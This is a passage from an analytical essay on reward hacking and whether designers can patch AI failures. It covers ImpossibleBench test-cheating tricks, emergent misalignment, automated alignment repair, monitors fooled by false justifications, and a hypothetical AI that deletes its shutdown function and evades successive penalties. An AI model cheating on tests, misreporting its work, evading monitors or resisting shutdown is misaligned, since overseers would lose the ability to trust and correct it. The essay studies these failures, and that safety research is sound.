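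Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. In his example, where the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer would choose the reward over the pizza. He argued that reinforcement learning would not normally produce agents whose main goal is reward. He later added that his essay covers model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without building in a world model for planning.

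METR makes a similar point about its own tests, which give the models no reward. When o3 cheats on them, it is presumably repeating behavior it learned in training, where cheating did earn reward. *Coding or Cheating?* likewise interprets models' search for leaked answers as a shortcut learned in training environments where the answers did leak. This would explain why they keep searching after someone has removed the leaks. The goblins fit Turner's account too, since a model can pick up a habit of mentioning goblins without aiming for a high score.

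The definition of an unforeseen maximum in MIRI's essays assumes that the AI itself ranks plans by U. If Turner is right, that assumption doesn't hold for these systems, because a trained network may not rank anything by its reward and may never look for the plan that would earn the most. The failure can still happen, because the training process searches and keeps whatever scores well. Evolution similarly turned some of Layzell's circuits into radios, though none of the circuits had a goal.

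Some recent results are harder to explain as habits. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built one setting in which the model answers a multiple-choice question after learning that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer. This is close to Turner's choice between reward and the task, and it was one of the three settings that models exploited most often. But a model might take the statement about the grader as a hint about which answer the user wants.

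*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, tests the question more directly. According to Rogero's summary, the researchers trained o3 to hold certain beliefs about what users and developers prefer and about what the grading algorithm prefers, then observed what it did when those preferences conflicted. It strongly favoured the grader, and more so as training progressed. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to aim at the grader's criteria, though that is not quite the same as aiming for the number that the training algorithm uses.

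The agents in the Hugging Face incident also reasoned at length about the scorer and planned how to influence it, so they were doing more than copying leaked answers out of habit. But some of them risked their own tasks to help others cheat, which an agent that cared only about its own reward would not have done. Many of these agents expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

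Turner's restriction to policy-gradient methods doesn't settle the question, because these methods can produce a network that does its own planning. Language models are also trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen whatever reasoning about graders they already do.

The two accounts predict different failures. An agent that has only learned habits should cheat mainly in situations that resemble its training, such as coding tasks with automatic tests. An agent that seeks the grader's approval could do so in any task it believes is being scored, and would look for new methods where the old ones don't work. Neither kind of agent has to be efficient relative to humans to fail in these ways.

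## Can designers correct the failures while they are still ahead of the system?

Designers who understand a task better than their AI does can catch it cheating, work out why, and change its goal, training or environment. Yudkowsky expects many of these fixes to stop working once the system becomes more capable, so a team could correct every failure it sees and still release something dangerous.

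### Two sources of patch resistance

According to Arbital's *Patch resistance*, people who call a problem patch-resistant think that most simple solutions will only make it reappear somewhere else, though they may still think it can be solved. Arbital traces most alleged cases to one of two sources.

A convergent instrumental strategy is a step that helps with almost any goal, such as staying switched on. Suppose programmers write a shutdown function into an AI that can edit its own code. The AI deletes the function, because it can achieve more if nobody turns it off. The programmers then subtract a million points from its score if it deletes or disables the function, so it writes another function that restarts it after each shutdown. They penalise it for running after a shutdown, so it builds a separate agent to carry on its work while it is off. Each penalty blocks one way of staying active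 but doesn't remove the AI's reason to stay active.

The other source is that people want something complicated but have given a simple description of it. The AI that turned from heroin to other ways of producing happiness is an example. In this essay's version, the programmers finally explain that happiness should come from real events, and the AI proposes putting everyone in a simulated world.

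The shutdown scenario requires an AI that plans and knows someone can switch it off. Patches to a badly specified goal can fail even when the system does neither. After Krcah patched the goal he had given his virtual creatures, they toppled over instead of standing tall.

Yudkowsky sees a precedent in the history of AI. Both burglars and earthquakes can set off a burglar alarm. Anyone who hears the alarm should suspect a burglar, but less so after learning that an earthquake has just happened. Researchers who represented everything in formal logic had no compact way to express this, so they kept adding rules for special cases. Causal models later captured the whole pattern, which made those rules unnecessary.

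The precedent supports Yudkowsky's diagnosis, but it also shows that patching can end when somebody finds the right structure. He thinks mathematical ability has such a structure, unlike human values, where getting one part right does little to fix the others. A system able to prove Fermat's Last Theorem on its own, for example, would probably not need separate programming to work out Gödel's theorem. He therefore suggests looking for a set of safety properties that are simple enough to specify or learn and that together make a powerful AI safe.

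He therefore predicts that whatever designers had to patch until it worked at capability level k will probably break badly at a level l, where l ≫ k. A direct test would be to patch a system, make the same system far more capable, and check whether the patch still holds. Most of the available evidence comes from easier tests, such as whether a patch survives a new task, a new prompt or a new opponent of similar ability.

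### Bans on new drugs

Yudkowsky compares the problem to businesses that keep to the letter of the law, and British drug policy offers a close parallel to his heroin story. In April 2010 the government banned mephedrone, a stimulant that shops had been selling openly, often labelled as plant food. The ban also covered a family of related chemicals. Sellers soon offered naphyrone, a related chemical whose slightly different ring of carbon atoms put it outside the legal definition. The government banned that too in July.

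Neither side was much cleverer than the other. Officials had their own chemists and knew substitutes would come, so they wrote the April ban to cover a family of chemicals. The ban still left a gap because some chemicals with similar effects fell outside that family.

The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 reversed the default by prohibiting the supply of any substance for its effect on the mind, apart from listed exemptions such as alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines. A molecule was no longer legal to supply just because it was new. Legal arguments shifted to the exemptions, and in 2017 two trials over nitrous oxide collapsed because judges accepted that the gas counted as a medicine. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading later the same year. Open sale in shops largely ended, though some of the trade passed to street dealers, who were breaking the law rather than exploiting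 a gap in it.

A rule of this kind works without a list of everything harmful, but it also forbids many harmless things. An equivalent rule for an AI would permit only actions that people have approved. Arbital calls this whitelisting and, in a note for a passage Yudkowsky never wrote, identifies it as a direct answer to the "more options" kind of context disaster. Whitelisting requires designers who can tell which actions are safe to approve, and the nitrous oxide trials show that it can be unclear what even a short list of exceptions covers.

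The British case supports only half of the claim about patches. Narrow bans failed against opponents of ordinary ability, so a patch can fail without its opponents becoming more intelligent. But the government could identify naphyrone once it was on sale, needed only three months to respond, and always kept the power to pass another law.

### Telling a model not to cheat

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how well several such patches work on language models. They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, one altered test expects a function to return 3 where the instructions imply 2. They told the models to follow the instructions when the two conflicted, so a model could pass only by cheating. One benchmark supplied 103 short, self-contained problems, and the other supplied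 349 tasks from real software projects, where a model has to work across many files.

The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often models cheated on the short problems. The loosest of four prompts told models to pass all the tests but not to modify them, and with it GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the problems whose tests contradicted each other. GPT-5's rate fell to 1% with the strictest prompt, which told models to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, and not to shape their code around the tests. The same prompt reduced o3's rate only to 33%, from over 85%.

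GPT-5 was the best-performing model in the study, so here the patch worked better on the stronger system. This is to be expected if a written instruction relies partly on the model's ability to understand and follow it. But on the software projects, a strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. A developer who had tested the wording only on short problems would have greatly overestimated its effect.

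Zhong and colleagues also made the test files read-only, so models could no longer pass by editing them. This worked especially well against Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly cheated that way. Models could still cheat in other ways. GPT-5 once wrote an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, so two contradictory tests both passed. Another trick was to count how often a test had called a function and return a different answer the second time. These are nearest unblocked strategies, and a programmer can easily understand them.

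Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, because the models no longer knew what they had to match, but it also made them worse at the original, solvable tasks. A third change left the tests visible and let the models stop and ask for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate then fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of ordinary performance, but Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

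The successful measures changed what the model could access or gave it an acceptable alternative to cheating. Neither approach required the researchers to list every trick. They did have to know where the model could cheat, which was easy because they had created that opportunity themselves.

One result suggests that models could cheat more as they become more capable. Models cheated more often on the impossible versions of tasks that were originally easy. Zhong and colleagues suspect that finding a shortcut in a difficult project also requires a good understanding of the code. If so, once a model understands the projects that now confuse it, it may find usable shortcuts in them.

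Cheating was also harder to catch afterwards on the larger software projects. Claude models acting as monitors detected 86% to 89% of cheating on the short problems. On the software projects, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and the more capable Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 justified returning an outdated setting as "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted this explanation even though the task was to stop preferring that setting.

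### Repairs that work only on familiar prompts

A patch can also seem to work because nobody has tested it where it fails. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on the company's own programming tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated tests, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that later training on human feedback left one of those models misaligned in some contexts but not others. Another remedy, inoculation prompting, substantially reduced the problem. It tells the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable there, so that the model has less reason to learn that it is a bad assistant in general.

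Dubiński and colleagues tested both sorts of remedy in small experiments. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it questions such as how to make a quick buck. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. But a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22% of the time when asked to format its answers like code.

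Training on good conversations after the bad code worked better, and a developer might do this to repair a faulty model. After 10,000 such examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. With the code format, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned, compared with none from the original model. A developer who relied on the standard questions would have missed nearly all of this small remainder.

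Researchers tested inoculation prompting on training data that taught GPT-4.1 to answer as Adolf Hitler whenever a question used a particular format. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format said they were Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and seven of them did so at most 1% of the time. But repeating the instruction with the question raised the rate to nearly 100%. Some of the models also went back to answering as Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

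These repairs failed even though the model had not become more capable. Arbital compares testing to drawing from barrels, and here a prompt that looked like programming was enough to count as a different barrel. People could have foreseen the failures, since Dubiński and colleagues found them by asking what the bad training examples had looked like. A team that doesn't know which of its training examples are bad can't run that check. The researchers also found that the remedies often reduced misbehaviour even when the trigger was present, and that less misbehaviour remained after inoculation when models trained on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning.

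Evidence from other models makes this less certain. In 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom, working at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with four openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In one version, the prompt described three ways to cheat and told the models not to use them. Reinforcement learning still rewarded any way of passing the tests, and all four models learned to cheat under most training settings. A prohibition in the prompt is therefore a weak fix if training keeps rewarding the forbidden behaviour.

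The wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One model took the misaligned option 65% of the time in a test about framing a colleague, but at most 5.5% in its other tests. Inoculation prompting gave unclear results, and the highest misalignment rates on two tests came from models that had received it. The researchers suggest several possible reasons why their findings differ from Anthropic's, including the size of the models and the small number of tricks available to learn.

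Golechha and colleagues also noticed a possible side effect, more relevant to repair, of the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model. In two training runs that differed only in this penalty, the model under the stronger penalty cheated about as often, but its written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. They don't claim to have established the cause. If the effect is real, a safeguard against one problem can make another harder to see.

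### Automated repair

The most favourable evidence for patching comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Chen and colleagues used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one processor, and shared their results.

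Each problem had three to five benchmarks. For a benchmark b on which a perfect score is 1, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed(b) = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

They combined these fractions with a geometric mean. Because this multiplies the fractions together, a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall, however well it did on the rest. They also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

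The best method for each of the ten problems improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In nearly every case it also reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations with an AI auditor called Petri. But when the agents optimised against a single benchmark, the result did not generalise. This fits the diagnosis behind patch resistance, because a fix aimed at one symptom left the rest of the problem in place. It also suggests that targeting several different symptoms at once is a partial remedy.

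The agents mitigated the failures but did not eliminate them. In two comparison runs on flattery, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap to a perfect score. The agents also beat the best proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems the researchers tackled. But each researcher had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing results, while the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts.

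The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, but Chen and colleagues reapplied each method to the larger model. Their result need not contradict Yudkowsky's prediction about level k and level l, because they showed only that the same repair methods can work on a more capable system. They didn't show that a small model, once repaired, stays repaired as it gains ability, and they say they haven't tested whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

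If developers can cheaply repeat a repair for each new model, it may not matter much that old repairs stop working. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour. But it is difficult to know when to repeat the repair, because that requires a test that still detects the problem.

In another experiment, a slightly weaker model repaired a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's safety training. It worked on all ten problems together, because fixing one can worsen another. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution used about 2,400 examples and reached 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. So a repairer doesn't have to be more capable than the system it repairs. However, the two models scored 156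 and 158 on the researchers' chosen index of general capability, so the experiment gives little evidence about repair when the gap is large. The audit was also the measure that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve.

The agents sometimes cheated in their own research. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods they proposed. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to evade detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

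This approach depends on having a benchmark for the failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, concerns research that has no such benchmark. It argues that AIs doing safety research could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other AIs notice, even if none of the AIs intends sabotage. Developers would then release a dangerous system while believing they had made it safe. Chen and colleagues accept this distinction between research with and without benchmarks, and they chose their ten problems partly because a score rather than someone's judgement decides whether a fix has worked.

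### Can tests show that a system is safe?

The older dispute over safety tests raises similar questions. John Danaher described a reply that critics of AI doom might make, which he called the safety test objection, and Yudkowsky answered it with the comparison to barrels.

Arbital lists other ways the objection could fail. The fastest project might have careless leaders. Designers might find that no AI they can build passes a strict test, and relax the test. The confinement might leak, because the people watching the AI connect it to the rest of the world. Or the AI might modify itself before it is clever enough to understand the consequences. Only the last comes from the AI's own limitations, and better management could prevent some of the others.

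Danaher worried about where Yudkowsky's sort of answer leads, and compared it to sceptical theism. Some people argue that pointless suffering disproves a good God. Sceptical theists reply that God knows far more than people do, so suffering that looks pointless may have a purpose humans can't see. In a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher explains that critics think this reply has devastating consequences, because it stops people from drawing ordinary conclusions from what they observe. He thought warnings about superintelligence had the same structure. If an AI can always be pretending, no amount of good behaviour could rule out a later betrayal.

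Yudkowsky accepts this for outward behaviour in the short term, as his example of the con man implies. He doesn't think it leads to general scepticism, because a con man has an obvious motive for seeming honest, whereas the supposed link between malaria and a benevolent plan is strained. He also allows that designers might get other evidence by monitoring an AI's thinking closely enough to record its first intention to hide something, before it has learned how.

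A simple calculation shows how much the two sides can agree on. Let s be the probability that a new AI is safe, and m the probability that it is unsafe but will behave well in every test. Suppose the tests catch every other unsafe AI. Then

P(safe | passes every test) = s / (s + m)

Suppose a system has a 50% chance of being safe and a 10% chance, m, of being unsafe but passing the designers' tests anyway. Passing raises the probability that it is safe to 83%, and more tests of the same kind can't raise it further. If m is 1%, passing raises it to 98%. If m is 50%, passing leaves it at 50%, and the designers learn nothing. The disagreement is largely about m, which should be small for a system that can't model its testers and may be large for one that can.

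Some evidence suggests that m is above zero for existing models. Golechha and colleagues found that telling one of their misaligned models it was being evaluated reduced its bad behaviour more than telling it to act ethically did. They caution that they tried only two models and that the differences were small. Reading a model's reasoning can also expose a pretence, as it did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which discussed their cheating openly. But the effect of the training penalty on reasoning suggests that designers can't assume they will always have this evidence.

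### Would sensible designers rely on patches at all?

Paul Christiano, apparently the "Paul" who thought that reasonable people would never rely on improvised penalties, took Yudkowsky's examples as reasons to reject that whole kind of design. He argued that people who want something they can't define have to build a system that doesn't maximise an explicit definition. He suspected that he and Yudkowsky differed mainly about whether developers would be sensible enough to see this.

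Current practice falls somewhere between the two. "Pass all the tests, but don't modify them" is a goal with a patch attached, and models got around it in the ways Yudkowsky's argument would predict. Yet a system that optimized only for passing would have ignored the stricter prompt that cut GPT-5's cheating to 1%. Language models have learned something about what people mean, and a patch in plain English can draw on that, while a 100-point penalty for heroin can't. Christiano's objection to the heroin story is therefore fair for current systems, but it doesn't show that training has removed the pressure to exploit a faulty score.

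Yudkowsky's later essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) makes an argument that doesn't depend on penalties. If an AI is smarter than its overseers in the domain where it works, they can't go through all the possibilities it examined or see all the consequences of its plan. He concludes that checking each plan before carrying it out can't make such a system safe, at least if the plans are powerful enough to change the world's situation.

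People can sometimes check what they couldn't have invented, as the grandmasters did when they learned some of AlphaZero's ideas. The argument is strongest where a plan's success depends on facts the checkers don't know, as with the air conditioner in the eleventh century, or where the planner has a reason to make a bad plan look good. The false claim of backward compatibility fooled a monitor that was not much less capable than the model it was checking.

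Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) questions whether people would need to check such plans at all. Drexler expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. A translation service could be far better than any human translator without having plans for the world. On this view, designers would keep building systems like the chess programs in Yudkowsky's example, which have no arms.

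Drexler's proposal would keep each system's option space narrow even as its ability grew. The hidden tests in *ImpossibleBench* show on a small scale that such limits can work, but hiding the tests also made the models worse at honest programming. Customers who want an agent to run a whole software project will want to give it wide access. Services can also combine, and in the Hugging Face incident the agents did things together that OpenAI had isolated them to prevent. The proposal needs somebody to keep the boundaries in place against both pressures.

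### What designers lose when they fall behind

Designers who fall behind a system could lose three abilities, though not necessarily all at once. Prediction is the easiest to lose. The British government didn't foresee naphyrone, and METR didn't foresee how o3 would reach its scoring code, but both recognised what had happened once they saw it. Designers of an uncontainable system lack this kind of foresight by definition. They can partly compensate with firm limits on what the system can reach, or with broad rules that don't depend on predicting the next strategy. Chen and colleagues also propose training AI forecasters to predict a new model's likely failures from those of earlier versions.

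Inspection means that designers recognise a bad plan or result once they can see it. Losing this ability is more serious, because designers who don't know something is wrong have no reason to attempt a repair. Inspection can fail well before a system is generally smarter than people, if the work is too long to read or the system's stated reasoning doesn't match what it does. If a system were strongly uncontainable, designers couldn't recognise a bad plan even after reading all of it carefully. AI monitors can help if somebody can check the monitors.

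To repair a system, designers must still be able to change it, and the change must do what they intended. For now they can retrain a model whether or not it would choose to be retrained, and Claude Sonnet 5's work on a slightly stronger model suggests that being slightly less capable than the model does not prevent this. The shutdown story describes how designers could lose this ability. If an AI gained from avoiding changes, and was instrumentally efficient relative to its designers at avoiding them, it would use every evasion they could think of or something better. A patch that only forbade the evasions they had thought of would then be useless, and they would need to have removed the AI's reason for evading changes while they could still change it.
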